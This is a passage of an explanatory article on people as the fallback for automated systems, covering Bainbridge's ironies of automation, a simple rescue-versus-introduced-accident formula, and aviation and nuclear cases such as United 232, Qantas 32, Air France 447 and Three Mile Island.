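# People as the Fallback for Automated Systems, and the Errors They Introduce

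## What does it mean to make a person the fallback for an automated system?

An automated system is a machine or program that does a task a person would otherwise do, without continuous human control. Autopilots hold an aircraft's height and heading, controllers in a chemical plant keep temperatures and pressures within limits, and driver-assistance software steers cars along motorways. Most of these systems still have a pilot, control-room operator or driver, partly to do what the automation cannot do and partly because it sometimes fails. Engineers use the term "human in the loop" for a person who must approve, monitor or be ready to correct what an automated system does. If the design relies on that person to restore or take over control after a failure, the person is also the system's human fallback.

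As early as 1951, ten psychologists advising the US Air Navigation Development Board on the future of air traffic control urged "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor complex automatic machines and take over when the machines broke down (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*). They also valued human flexibility as insurance against complete breakdown in an emergency. Both judgements can be right, so a person's value as the fallback depends on how often people save such systems and how often they cause the accident themselves.

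### Faults, failures and fault tolerance

Much of the vocabulary comes from computing. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines terms broadly enough to cover systems that include people. An imaginary tank, in which an automatic controller keeps the water at a set level, can illustrate these definitions.

A fault is the cause of a problem, such as a stuck float that no longer measures the water level in a tank. The fault produces an error, which is a wrong state inside the system. In this case, the controller is using the wrong water level. A failure occurs when the system stops doing its job correctly, which here means that the tank overflows. A fault can exist for a long time without producing an error, and many errors never become failures. Any attempt to rescue the system has to happen between the fault and the failure.

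Redundancy means having more parts than the job needs, such as three floats instead of one. Fault tolerance is the ability to keep working, or to stay safe, after a part fails. For example, the controller compares the three floats, ignores the one that disagrees and holds the level. Redundancy does not guarantee fault tolerance, because three floats from the same bad batch may all stick at the same time. Engineers call this a common-mode failure.

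Fail-safe design means planning for failures so that they do little harm. In the tank, a spring shuts the inlet valve whenever the power goes off. This brings the tank to a safe stop, a condition that a system can reach by itself and in which the failure does no further damage. Graceful degradation means losing performance step by step instead of all at once. If one of the tank's three pumps fails, the tank still fills at two-thirds of its usual speed.

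Making a person the fallback for an automated system means treating that person as part of the system. Avižienis and colleagues observe that repair counts as fault tolerance if "the system" includes the people who do the repairing, and the same reasoning covers an operator who closes a valve by hand. The operator is in this sense a spare component, but one that can improvise and that introduces faults of its own. Avižienis and colleagues classify harmful human actions as faults, alongside adverse physical events. They also define trust as accepted dependence, and measure it by how far a system lacks the means to tolerate another's failures. By that measure, a design with no safe stop and no backup except its operator places complete trust in the operator, whether or not anyone intended this.

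### Approving, monitoring and taking over

People in the loop do three different jobs. One is to approve an action beforehand. The tank's controller proposes to open the drain, and nothing happens until the operator presses a key. The operator usually has time to decide, because the system waits, but judging the proposal can be difficult. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper mainly about process plants. A computer may weigh more factors than a person can, faster and by more exact criteria. The person cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only ask whether its decision looks acceptable. If the designers installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear what the person should judge by. Bainbridge made this point about monitoring, but it applies just as well to approval.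 It has most force where the person knows nothing that the computer does not. An operator who knows that a repair crew is in the drain can refuse the request without following the calculation behind it.

In monitoring, the automation acts without needing a person's approval, and the person watches for signs that something is wrong. Fitts and colleagues considered this one of the worst kinds of work for keeping people alert. Vigilance research, the study of how well people watch for rare events, did much to shape that view. They proposed that machines check people instead, so that no controller could assign two aircraft to the same block of space. They inferred this from what psychologists knew at the time, and asked for it to be tested in places such as power plants and military lookout posts.

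Takeover is the transfer of control from automation to a person, beginning with the first warning and ending with stable manual control. Unlike the other two jobs, it requires someone who can run the system by hand. Some organisations ask the monitor only to call a more experienced colleague. As Bainbridge noted, this just moves the difficulty to the colleague, who may be equally out of practice.

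An airline pilot may do all three jobs in one flight. The jobs still need separate treatment because skill at one is weak evidence of skill at another, and someone who is careful about approving actions may have no skill at operating the controls.

### The steps of a recovery

A person who recovers a failing system has to notice that something is wrong, diagnose it, decide what to do, act, and then either stabilise the system or shut it down. Each step can fail in a different way.

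People notice a failure most easily when the system signals it. But alarms can also fail, either by sounding falsely or by staying silent when they should sound. Bainbridge recommended alarms for any rare event that an operator must notice quickly, and even alarms on the alarms if necessary, but she also warned that a mass of flashing red lights confuses people. Less obviously, automation can hide a problem by compensating for it. If the tank springs a slow leak, the controller keeps opening the inlet further to hold the level. The gauge reads normal until the inlet is fully open. The level then begins to drop, and the controller cannot add water any faster.

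Diagnosis means finding the cause of a symptom. A falling gauge could mean a leak, a dead pump or a stuck float, and each needs a different remedy. Situation awareness, which means knowing what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next, helps the operator tell them apart. Bainbridge described operators of manual plants who came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get this feel for the process. Someone who must take over suddenly has had no time to do this and has to work from what the displays show at that moment.

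A person who diagnoses a failure correctly can still choose the wrong remedy or take too long to choose one. Written procedures help with the failures their writers foresaw, but they cannot cover everything, so in practice designers expect the operator to fill the gaps. Bainbridge found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence.

In the acting step, the operator may reach for the wrong switch, or correct too strongly or too late. An operator who is out of practice may make the process oscillate around its target. The operator must then also work out whether the odd readings come from the original fault or from their own clumsy corrections.

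The last step depends a lot on the system. Where stopping is simple and cheap, Bainbridge would let the automation do it. If the tank's valve closes by itself, nobody has to step in. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so somebody or something has to keep flying it. How fast the failure develops matters as much. If operators can safely leave a process alone for several minutes, they have time to work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. If a failure develops within seconds, as it can in a pressurised-water reactor, she held that only a reliable automatic response will do, and that nobody should build the plant if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. For failures of intermediate speed, thoroughly drilled manual responses may give operators some extra time. People are therefore left as the fallback mostly for failures slow enough to think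 about, in systems that cannot simply stop.

The risk of failure also grows with each step. If a person has a 95% chance of completing each of the five steps after succeeding at the one before, they have only about a 77% chance of completing the whole recovery.

### Fail gracefully, or fail obviously?

Fitts and colleagues are best known for a list of eleven items comparing people with the machines of their day. They concluded that people were better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling what was relevant, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and using judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly and precisely, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, deducing and calculating, and doing many things at once. Fitts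 and colleagues added that nobody could foresee what machines might do later, and several of the advantages they listed for people, including pattern recognition, are now out of date.

By 1983, according to Bainbridge, lists of this type also credited people with graceful degradation. The phrase is not among the original eleven items, and in 1951 Fitts and colleagues offered only a guess about overload. Automatic telephone exchanges had broken down completely in disasters, and informed opinion held that human switchboard operators would have got at least some calls through. Fitts and colleagues called any general rule on this point "highly problematical" and suggested testing it against the records of exchanges in wartime, floods and partial power failures. Later lists stated the supposed human advantage with more confidence than the original guess supports.

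Bainbridge objected to copying people's graceful degradation in machines that people must monitor. When a machine gets worse little by little, as with the leaking tank, the person monitoring it has nothing definite to see, so she thought automatic systems should "fail obviously". A system can degrade gracefully and still fail obviously if it loses performance in steps and announces each one. Avižienis and colleagues include this in their scheme, where a system that drops into a reduced mode of service signals the change to its users. The tank could keep its level and also report that its inlet is open unusually wide. Silent degradation is the dangerous kind, at least where a person is the fallback. But every added signal is another alarm to interpret and another device that can fail.

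### The tasks that automation leaves to people

Bainbridge's central argument is that a designer who regards operators as unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and they tend to include the hardest one, dealing with abnormal conditions. Automation also removes the routine work that kept up operators' manual skill and knowledge of the process. An expert who has only monitored for a long time may therefore be a novice again when they have to take over, which happens when something has already gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. Automation does not eliminate human error either, because designers also make errors. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

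This reasoning appeared four years after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. Strauch recounts in *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 tribute that borrows her title, that investigators found operator errors had contributed to the accident, and that managers, designers and regulators called for removing operators from such systems. He judged the problems she had raised to be still unresolved. Her argument applies most strongly to automation that rarely fails. She made an exception for systems with frequent alarms, where operators get plenty of experience during a normal day.

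### Rescues against introduced accidents

A person makes a system safer if their rescues outweigh the accidents they introduce. A rescue is a case in which the person prevents or lessens an accident that a failure would otherwise have caused. An introduced accident is one that would not have happened without the person's action or omission. People do both. Swaton, Neboyan and Lederman report in *Human factors in the operation of nuclear power plants* that human error accounts for a considerable proportion of safety-related incidents at these plants, but that human intervention can be very effective if the operators thoroughly understand the situation in the plant.

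Let *f* be the rate of dangerous automation failures, meaning those that would end in an accident if nobody stepped in. Let *r* be the share of them that the person recovers, and *e* the rate of introduced accidents. Without the person the accident rate is *f*. With the person it is

*f* × (1 − *r*) + *e*

and this is lower than *f* only if *f* × *r* is greater than *e*. A failed rescue belongs in the first term and not in *e*, because the accident was coming anyway.

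As automation improves, a human fallback can start to cause more accidents than it prevents. In an invented example, suppose the automation fails dangerously 10 times per million hours, and the person recovers 90 per cent of these failures but introduces 2 accidents per million hours. One failure goes unrecovered and the person adds 2 accidents, so the accident rate falls from 10 to 3. Now suppose engineers improve the automation until it fails dangerously only once per million hours. The person, who gets less practice, recovers half of those failures and still introduces 2 accidents. The rate is now 2.5, compared with 1 for the automation alone.

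The operating company could easily misread this second case. Its accident rate has dropped from 3 to 2.5, so the new system with its human fallback looks like a modest success, and the company has no record of the rate of 1 it would have had without the person. Training the person to recover more failures would not be enough to make the fallback worthwhile, because even someone who recovered every failure (*r* = 1) would still introduce 2 accidents. A person who recovers half the failures is worth having only if *e* is below 0.5.

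*e* might fall, because someone who touches the controls less often has fewer chances to do harm. Holding it at 2 is an assumption made to keep the example clear. The formula also gives all accidents equal weight, which would mislead if the person prevented crashes but caused scraped wingtips.

The rates *f* and *e* are harder to measure than to put into a formula. The rate *f* describes a system running with nobody in charge, and few organisations have ever run an airliner or a reactor that way. Investigators may also disagree about which rate an error belongs to. When a confusing display leads an operator to shut the wrong valve, one investigator may blame the operator and another the designer. Bainbridge reported that people who had collected figures on designer errors were reluctant to publish them for much the same reason, since some kinds of error are recorded more readily than others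 and people disagree about where an error began.

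## What do people do when they rescue a failing system?

Information about rescues is limited even in aviation, because airlines and investigators collect much more information about pilots' mistakes than about the problems pilots fix. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), which brought together the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), airlines, manufacturers, pilots and researchers, noted this gap. After reviewing accidents, incidents and observations of ordinary flights, the group found that pilots frequently mitigate safety and operational risks, and that the aviation system "is designed to rely on that mitigation" (Finding 1).

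When regulators approve a new kind of operation, they sometimes accept less precise or less rigorously assured equipment because they assume pilots will make up the difference. For example, a crew may check the aircraft's position on a map display at the start of the take-off run, instead of having a system correct it automatically. Some holding patterns in navigation databases are wrong, and the industry expects pilots to catch them.

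Much of what Finding 1 covers is ordinary adaptation, such as a pilot flying around a thunderstorm, which is useful but doesn't mean any automation has failed. Only one flight in ten goes as the crew originally planned it and entered it in the flight computer, and bad weather poses a threat on almost 60 per cent of normal flights.

The working group's Finding 3, that pilots successfully manage equipment malfunctions in normal operations, is closer to what a human fallback does. Malfunctions were a threat on 20 per cent of normal flights and in more than half of the major incidents that the group reviewed, but investigators named them as a factor in only 15 per cent of the accidents. These figures don't measure how well pilots cope, because each is a share of a different set of flights and none comes from tracking malfunctions to their outcomes. The group also warned that pilots cope less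 well when they lack knowledge of the system or do not understand what state the aircraft is in, which matters most when no checklist fits the failure.

### Fourteen flights that ended better than expected

In *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation*, a study for the FAA, Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj (2023) examined what crews do in such cases. They chose 14 airline accidents between 1988 and 2018 that had ended better than expected, drawing on an FAA database of lessons learned and a pilots' union's list of airmanship awards. They then searched accident reports, articles, interviews and television documentaries for the actions that had helped.

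They classified these actions using a framework that the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen published in 1983, which separates three levels of performance. Skill-based performance is practised routine that needs little conscious attention, such as flying by hand in clear weather. In rule-based performance, a person recognises a known problem and applies a stored "if this, then that" rule, as a pilot does when working through the checklist for an engine failure. Knowledge-based performance begins when no rule fits. The person has to reason from an understanding of how the system works, think of a possible solution, and test it mentally or by trying it.

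People need knowledge-based reasoning to handle novel failures, because a rule can exist only for a situation somebody has met or foreseen. Conventional automation has the same limit, since its designers write its rules in advance. But knowledge-based reasoning is the most demanding of the three levels of performance and usually the slowest.

Sarter and colleagues added a kind of behaviour between following a rule and inventing a solution. Crews often had a procedure but saw that it did not quite fit. After an engine broke up on Southwest 1380 in 2018, the captain landed with the wing flaps at 5 degrees instead of the 15 degrees in the checklist, because she doubted she could control the aircraft otherwise. On Air France 066, the flight computer calculated a height at which the aircraft should have been able to hold its speed on three engines, but it left out the drag of the wrecked fourth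 engine. The captain therefore descended in steps until the speed held.

The study lists adapted rules on 12 of the 14 flights and knowledge-based actions on 12. Some of the knowledge-based actions are impressive. After both engines failed, the captain of a Scandinavian Airlines jet deliberately flew into treetops to slow its descent before it hit a field. Others are closer to common sense, such as the Air France crew's choice of an airport away from high mountains.

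### United 232: steering with the engines

On 19 July 1989 a United Airlines DC-10 was cruising on autopilot at 37,000 feet with 296 people aboard when the engine in its tail broke apart. The fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems that powered the flight controls, a common-mode failure that left no backup. The manufacturer, the FAA and the airline had thought losing all three so unlikely that nobody had written a procedure for it.

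According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1990), the crew heard a bang at 15:16. They saw from their instruments that the tail engine had failed and began the shutdown checklist. The flight engineer then noticed that hydraulic pressure was at zero. The aircraft was descending in a right turn and did not respond to either pilot's controls. The captain, Alfred Haynes, reduced thrust on the left engine, and the wings came level. An emergency generator that drove a spare hydraulic pump made no difference. The crew contacted the airline's maintenance engineers, who had nothing to suggest.

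At about 15:29 an off-duty United instructor, Denny Fitch, came forward from the passenger cabin and took over the throttles, which left the captain and first officer free to work the other controls. More thrust on one side turned the aircraft. The nose also rose and fell in long, slow swings. The crew countered this by adding power as it dropped and reducing power as it rose, and they had to learn by feel how much to use. Because the aircraft kept pulling to the right, they flew a corkscrew path of mostly right turns to Sioux City, Iowa.

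They arrived lined up with a closed runway, shorter than the one controllers had intended. Haynes decided that trying to reach the longer one was riskier. The aircraft came down at an average of 215 knots, sinking at 1,620 feet per minute. About 100 feet above the ground, the nose and the right wing dropped. The wingtip struck first, and the aircraft rolled over and caught fire. The official count is 111 dead and 185 survivors, one of whom died of injuries 31 days later.

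The autopilot could not help because it steers through the same control surfaces that had stopped moving. It had not been built to steer with the engines, as the crew did. Investigators later had DC-10 pilots re-enact the flight in a simulator, and those pilots could not control the swings with any precision. Sarter and colleagues report that the NTSB concluded that a successful runway landing was not possible in that condition, that nobody could have trained for it, and that the crew had "greatly exceeded reasonable expectations". United 232 was a rescue in the sense that the crew made an accident they could not prevent less severe.

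### Qantas 72: false data in the flight computers

On Qantas 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008, the automation kept working but acted on wrong information. Three separate units supplied the flight control computers with data such as airspeed and angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. According to *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, one unit began sending intermittent bursts of false values, and two minutes later the computers responded by pitching the aircraft down.

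The designers had planned for a faulty unit. The computers compared the three angles of attack and, if they agreed, used the average of two of them. If one of those two values differed from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. But the designers had not allowed for several bursts of false values 1.2 seconds apart, which the computers could accept in rare circumstances.

The autopilot disconnected and the crew received many warnings, some of an imminent stall and others of flying too fast. The captain began to fly by hand. The nose then dropped to 8.4 degrees below level, violently enough to throw people and luggage around the cabin, and the aircraft lost 650 feet. The pilots had it back at its assigned height within 20 seconds. About two and a half minutes later it pitched down again, less steeply, and they recovered in 16 seconds.

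The captain worked out that his own main display was unreliable, and flew with the standby instruments and the first officer's display instead. He left the second autopilot off because he could react faster by hand if the nose dropped again. He descended in wide left turns, kept the speed below 330 knots, and landed at Learmonth in Western Australia.

The computers could compare three numbers with one another, but they could not detect when an apparently valid number made no sense given the rest of the flight. A pilot who gets stall and overspeed warnings together in steady cruise has good reason to doubt both.

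It is less clear here than on United 232 what the crew prevented. The first pitch-down came without warning, and most of the harm was probably done before anyone could have stopped it. Twelve people were seriously injured and 107 had minor injuries. The ATSB found that at least 60 passengers were seated without their seat belts fastened. Nobody can know how the flight would have ended without pilots, but the autopilot had already disconnected, so by design they had to fly the aircraft.

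### Qantas 32: too many alerts

Four minutes after Qantas 32 left Singapore on 4 November 2010, one of the Airbus A380's four engines burst. Fragments punctured the wing and damaged the fuel system, hydraulics, brakes and flight controls. The aircraft's monitoring system then presented the crew with alert after alert, each with its own procedure. Sarter and colleagues give the number of messages as nearly 60 in one passage and 137 in another, both far more than a crew normally faces.

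The pilots shut down the engine and checked that they could still control the aircraft. They had plenty of fuel, so they circled near the airport to work out what was wrong. Five pilots happened to be on the flight deck, including two who were there to check other pilots' work. The captain flew while the others dealt with the alerts. The second officer went into the cabin to look at the damage and saw fuel leaking from the left wing.

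As the left wing lost fuel, the monitoring system flagged the imbalance, and the procedure was to move fuel from the undamaged right wing. The crew decided not to, because they did not trust the damaged fuel system and might have lost the transferred fuel as well. They spent about 50 minutes working through the procedures that did apply.

The crew then had to work out whether they could stop on the runway. The aircraft was about 50 tons above its maximum landing weight, and the landing software could not produce an answer. The crew realised that the calculation was based on a wet runway. When they corrected this to dry, the software predicted that they would stop with 330 feet to spare. The captain set matching thrust on the two outer engines and controlled the speed with the remaining inner one. After the landing, fuel was still leaking and the brakes were very hot. Firefighters sprayed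 foam, and the passengers left by stairs because using the slides would have risked injuries. None of the 469 people aboard was hurt.

The monitoring system was good at detecting individual faults and matching them to procedures. It could not combine the faults into one account of a damaged wing or determine that a correct response to one fault would make another worse. Part of the difference was that the second officer could get information by looking out of a window, and the computer had no equivalent. A camera might narrow that gap, but someone or something would still have to interpret the picture.

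The fuel decision could easily have been different, as it was on an earlier flight in the same study, Air Transat 236 in 2001. The crew saw a fuel imbalance and moved fuel towards the low side before they knew that a fuel line there had fractured. The transferred fuel leaked away, and both engines eventually stopped over the Atlantic. The crew then glided about 75 miles to an airport in the Azores, which is why the flight counts as a rescue.

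### Why similar failures ended differently

Sarter and colleagues also compared five flights that lost power in both engines. Three were from their set of 14, and many people died in the other two.

| Flight | Why power was lost | Height at failure | Communication | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACA 110 (1988) | Rain and hail entered both engines | 16,500 ft | Good | 1 minor injury among 45 aboard |
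| Scandinavian 751 (1991) | Ice from the wings damaged both engines | About 3,000 ft | Good | 92 injuries among 129 aboard, no deaths |
| Air Transat 236 (2001) | Fuel leak | 39,000 and 33,000 ft | Good | 18 injuries among 306 aboard, no deaths |
| Tuninter 1153 (2005) | Fuel ran out because of wrongly fitted gauges | 23,000 and 22,000 ft | Good in the cockpit, poor with the controller | 16 deaths among 39 aboard |
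| TransAsia 235 (2015) | One engine failed and the crew shut down the other | About 1,500 ft | Poor in the cockpit, late distress call | 43 deaths among 58 aboard |

Altitude does not explain which flights succeeded, because both the successful and unsuccessful flights included failures at high and low altitudes. Sarter and colleagues point to communication and calm. The crews of the three successful flights communicated effectively with each other and with controllers, and showed no sign of panic. On Tuninter 1153, a pilot started praying, and the crew had to repeat requests because the controller's English was limited. The TransAsia crew did not cross-check each other's actions and shut down the engine that was still working.

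Good communication very likely helps, but five flights are too few to show how much. Air Transat 236 was within gliding distance of an airport partly because controllers had earlier moved its route about 60 miles south. The Tuninter aircraft came down in the sea 23 nautical miles short of Palermo after its crew, whose gauges showed plenty of fuel, repeatedly tried to restart engines that had none. On TransAsia 235, the crew themselves caused the double engine failure. Crews may also stay calm partly because they have a workable plan, and so less reason to panic.

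### Petrov and the false missile warning

In the best-known rescue outside aviation, a person disbelieved an automated system. In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at a command centre south of Moscow that received data from early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then several more. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false, and he was right. The usual explanation is that the system had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches.

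By his own account, Petrov reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than a handful of missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed an attack. As on Qantas 72, this was knowledge-based reasoning. He compared a precise signal with what he knew about the world and found the signal implausible. But he later said he had not been certain, and in a real attack the same decision would have been a disastrous error.

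It is well established that the warning was false and that Petrov reported it as false. Much of the detail about his thinking comes from interviews he gave years later, because the incident stayed secret until after the Soviet Union collapsed. The popular claim that he prevented a nuclear war is not documented. His job was to assess warnings and pass them on. People above him would have decided whether to retaliate, and they might have waited for radar confirmation. Nobody knows what they would have done if he had reported the warning as genuine.

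### How much the rescues prove

Sarter and colleagues chose their 14 flights because the flights ended well. These cases show that crews can recover from failures that no designer planned for, but not how often they do. The 14 do not include a Japan Air Lines jumbo jet that also lost its hydraulic controls and crashed in 1985, killing 520 people. A study that counted the survivors of every total loss of hydraulics would make crews look less reliable as a fallback.

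The researchers also deliberately left out the crews' errors because they wanted to study positive contributions, but some of those errors mattered. On American Airlines 1400, the pilots interrupted an emergency checklist to do nonessential tasks, which prolonged an engine fire. The crew of Aloha 243, who landed a Boeing 737 after part of its cabin roof tore away, descended faster than the checklist for a damaged airframe advised. Both crews still landed with their passengers, but a full account of their contribution would also deduct the harm their errors caused.

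Luck was important too. On United 232, a spare pilot was sitting in first class. He had wondered about the Japan Air Lines crash and had practised flying with throttles alone in a simulator. The weather was clear and the land around Sioux City was flat. Hospitals and emergency services were changing shifts, so about twice the usual staff were available, and 285 members of the National Guard were on duty. Haynes put luck first among the reasons so many people survived. On half of the 14 flights, pilots beyond the normal two helped, often because they happened to be travelling.

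The two main sources are also not fully independent. Nadine Sarter, who led the 2023 study, had been a member of the 2013 working group. Kathy Abbott of the FAA co-chaired the group and was later one of the study's two FAA sponsors. The agreement between the two documents is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if unconnected teams had written them. The overlap does not undermine the facts of any flight, which come from official investigations.

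Some of the automation has also improved since these accidents. In 1995 NASA landed an MD-11, a successor to the DC-10, without the ordinary flight controls, using software that turned the pilot's commands into changes of engine thrust. After Qantas 72, Airbus changed the algorithm that had let the false data through. The automation's limits in those accidents were therefore not permanent. But in both cases engineers made the improvement after learning from an accident what they needed to build, so a person's advantage is greatest the first time a failure happens.

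Sarter and colleagues also claim, more broadly, that machines will lack the judgement for such situations for the foreseeable future. Much of their support comes from a 2021 article on the weaknesses of AI and from trials of cockpit assistants that they admit were less advanced than those now proposed. That evidence becomes outdated quickly and is weaker than their evidence from the accidents.

### Why such failures will continue

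According to the study, more novel failures should be expected regardless of what AI can do, because hidden flaws in hardware can survive inspection for years. The disaster on United 232 began with a defect in the metal of a fan disk, and the engine on Qantas 32 failed because the wall of an oil pipe was too thin. Better inspection on the ground should catch more of these flaws, but it would have to catch all of them to remove the problem.

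Software also has hidden flaws, and the more complex it becomes, the harder it is to test every combination of inputs. Sarter and colleagues use the label "n+1" for the general problem that, however many types of failure designers plan for, there is likely to be one more that they missed or dismissed as impossible. Because the parts of a modern aircraft are closely connected, one failure can also set off a flood of alerts from other systems that it affects.

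People interviewed by the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group suspected that failures without any checklist were becoming more common, because manufacturers now link systems that used to be separate and cannot test every way the combination might fail. This was an impression rather than a count. If it is right, pilots are needed more as a fallback but will find the role harder, since a more integrated aircraft is harder to understand. The working group accepted that airlines cannot train pilots for every malfunction, and recommended that pilots at least get guidance on what to do when no procedure exists.

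## How do human operators cause accidents in automated systems?

The case against a human fallback rests on accidents in which the automation was working, or had a survivable fault, until a person did the wrong thing. These accidents make up *e* in the formula *f* × (1 − *r*) + *e*. An accident belongs in *e* if it probably would not have happened had the person done nothing or been unable to intervene.

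The answer is always a reconstruction. It can also depend on how long the system is assumed to go unattended, because some systems can run alone for a minute but not for an hour. Accidents chosen because a person did harm can't show how common such harm is, just as 14 flights chosen because they succeeded couldn't show how often crews succeed.

### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

The British psychologist James Reason set out the usual classification in *Human Error* (1990). In a slip or a lapse, the operator has the right plan but fails to carry it out correctly. The operator of the imaginary water tank makes a slip by reaching for the inlet valve and turning the drain valve next to it, and a lapse by forgetting to close the drain after cleaning. In a mistake, the operator does what they intended, but the plan is wrong. They might decide that a falling gauge means the pump has failed,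 and start a spare pump when the tank is leaking. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule, such as silencing an alarm that keeps going off. People who commit violations don't usually want to cause damage, and Reason treated sabotage separately.

Mistakes are generally harder to catch than slips. An operator who turns the wrong valve by accident may notice at once that the result isn't what they wanted. But if an operator has misunderstood the problem and carried out their plan correctly, they may read the next few signs as evidence that they were right.

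### Air France 447: wrong inputs after a sudden handover

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris was cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, leaving two co-pilots in charge. According to the *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, France's civil aviation accident investigation agency, ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes used to measure airspeed. At 2:10:05 UTC, the speed readings became inconsistent. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers switched to a reduced mode that no longer prevented a stall.

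The aircraft began to roll to the right. The co-pilot at the controls overcorrected the roll and also pulled the nose up, although there was no reason to climb. The aircraft gained nearly 3,000 feet and lost speed. A stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and he kept pulling back for most of that time. When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected, the wing had already stalled. The remedy for a stall is to lower the nose, but none of the three pilots recognised that they were in one. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, killing all 228 people aboard. According to AeroSafety World (2012), this was within four and a half minutes of leaving cruise.

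The speed readings were wrong for about a minute at most. Even in the reduced mode, the computers hold the aircraft's vertical path roughly steady if nobody moves the stick, so the aircraft would probably have stayed near its original height until the readings came back, although someone might have had to level the wings. The BEA studied 13 earlier cases in which Airbus aircraft of the same family lost reliable airspeed in cruise. None crashed, and their heights mostly varied by about 1,000 feet, apart from some deliberate descents.

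By that test, Air France 447 was an introduced accident. But the aircraft would eventually have crashed without pilots too, because the autopilot does not switch itself back on. To prevent a crash, the pilots needed to do very little for a minute and then resume normal flight.

### Asiana 214: an action in the wrong mode

A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode of the automation but is wrong in the current mode. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014) describes the standard example. On 6 July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 was approaching San Francisco in clear weather. The radio beam that normally guides aircraft down to the runway was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent by eye. The pilot flying was an experienced captain but was still training on the 777.

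The aircraft was too high, so the pilot selected a mode called flight level change to descend faster. This mode takes the aircraft to whatever altitude the crew has set on the control panel. The crew had already set 3,000 feet, the altitude they would need if they abandoned the landing. The aircraft was below that, so the autopilot started to climb and the engines sped up. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.

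The autothrottle, which holds a chosen speed by adjusting engine power, responds by entering a state called "hold", in which it leaves the levers where the pilot put them. The pilot believed it was still controlling the speed, as it would have in most other modes.

At about 500 feet, the aircraft's speed and height looked roughly right, but the Flight Safety Foundation calls these indications deceptive because the engines were at idle and the aircraft was sinking too fast. The speed fell to about 103 knots, from the intended 137. The crew began to abandon the landing below 100 feet, too late for the engines to produce enough thrust. The aircraft struck the seawall in front of the runway, and three of the 307 people aboard died. The NTSB included the "unintended deactivation of automatic airspeed control" in the probable cause, along with the crew's poor management of the descent, inadequate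 monitoring of the speed and delay in abandoning the approach.

If the pilot had left the autothrottle in a mode that controls speed, it would very probably have kept the aircraft at 137 knots, though he might still have had to go around for a second attempt. It is less clear what would have happened with no crew at all, since without the radio beam the 777 could not have made its usual automatic landing on that runway. Someone had to fly the approach, but the pilot did not need to take over the speed and did so without knowing it.

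### TransAsia 235: the wrong engine

A wrong diagnosis caused one of the double engine failures that Sarter and colleagues compared, the loss of a TransAsia Airways ATR 72 in Taipei on 4 February 2015. The first fault was minor. According to AIN's *TransAsia Crash Report Cites Pilot Error* (2016), Taiwan's Aviation Safety Council concluded that an intermittent failure in the right engine's autofeather unit may have started the trouble. Autofeathering turns a propeller's blades edge-on to the wind to reduce drag from a dead engine. The right engine was still running, but its propeller had stopped pulling. The same automatic system raised the power of the left engine, as it should when an engine fails after take-off.

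The pilot flying a TransAsia aircraft disconnected the autopilot and announced that he would pull back engine one, the left engine. His colleague asked him to wait and cross-check, but he reduced its power anyway, and the aircraft slowed until the stall warning sounded. AIN's *Report Says TransAsia Pilot Shut Down Wrong Engine* (2015) recounts that he shut off the left engine 46 seconds after the right propeller had feathered. The crew later tried to restart the left engine, but they were too low. Gulf Times quotes the pilot as saying, "Wow, pulled back wrong throttle," before the aircraft came down in a river.

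The pilot named engine one before he touched its lever, so he seems to have done what he meant to do. In Reason's terms, that makes the error a mistake rather than a slip, although his last words sound like someone describing a slip of the hand. The crew also skipped the procedure that would have identified the failed engine, as FlightGlobal reported from the council's findings.

This is also a fairly clear case of operators introducing an accident. Aircraft like this one can normally take off and climb with one engine out, as the aviation analyst Daniel Tsang explained to DW. The autopilot was on and the left engine was producing extra power. If the pilots had not touched the levers, the aircraft would probably have kept climbing long enough for them to work through the checklist and return to the airport.

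### Three Mile Island and Überlingen: overriding automation that was right

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, a relief valve opened, and the reactor shut itself down within seconds. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The automation responded correctly at first. After about two minutes, the falling pressure triggered emergency pumps that began forcing water into the reactor.

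The operators concluded that the cooling system held too much water because they were watching the level in the pressuriser, an attached tank that normally holds a cushion of steam above the water. With the valve at the top of this tank open, its level rose even though the system as a whole was losing water. The operators had been trained never to let the tank fill completely, because without the steam they could lose control of the pressure. So a few minutes into the accident, they turned off one emergency pump and cut back the flow from the other. The upper part of the core eventually boiled dry, and about half of the core melted.

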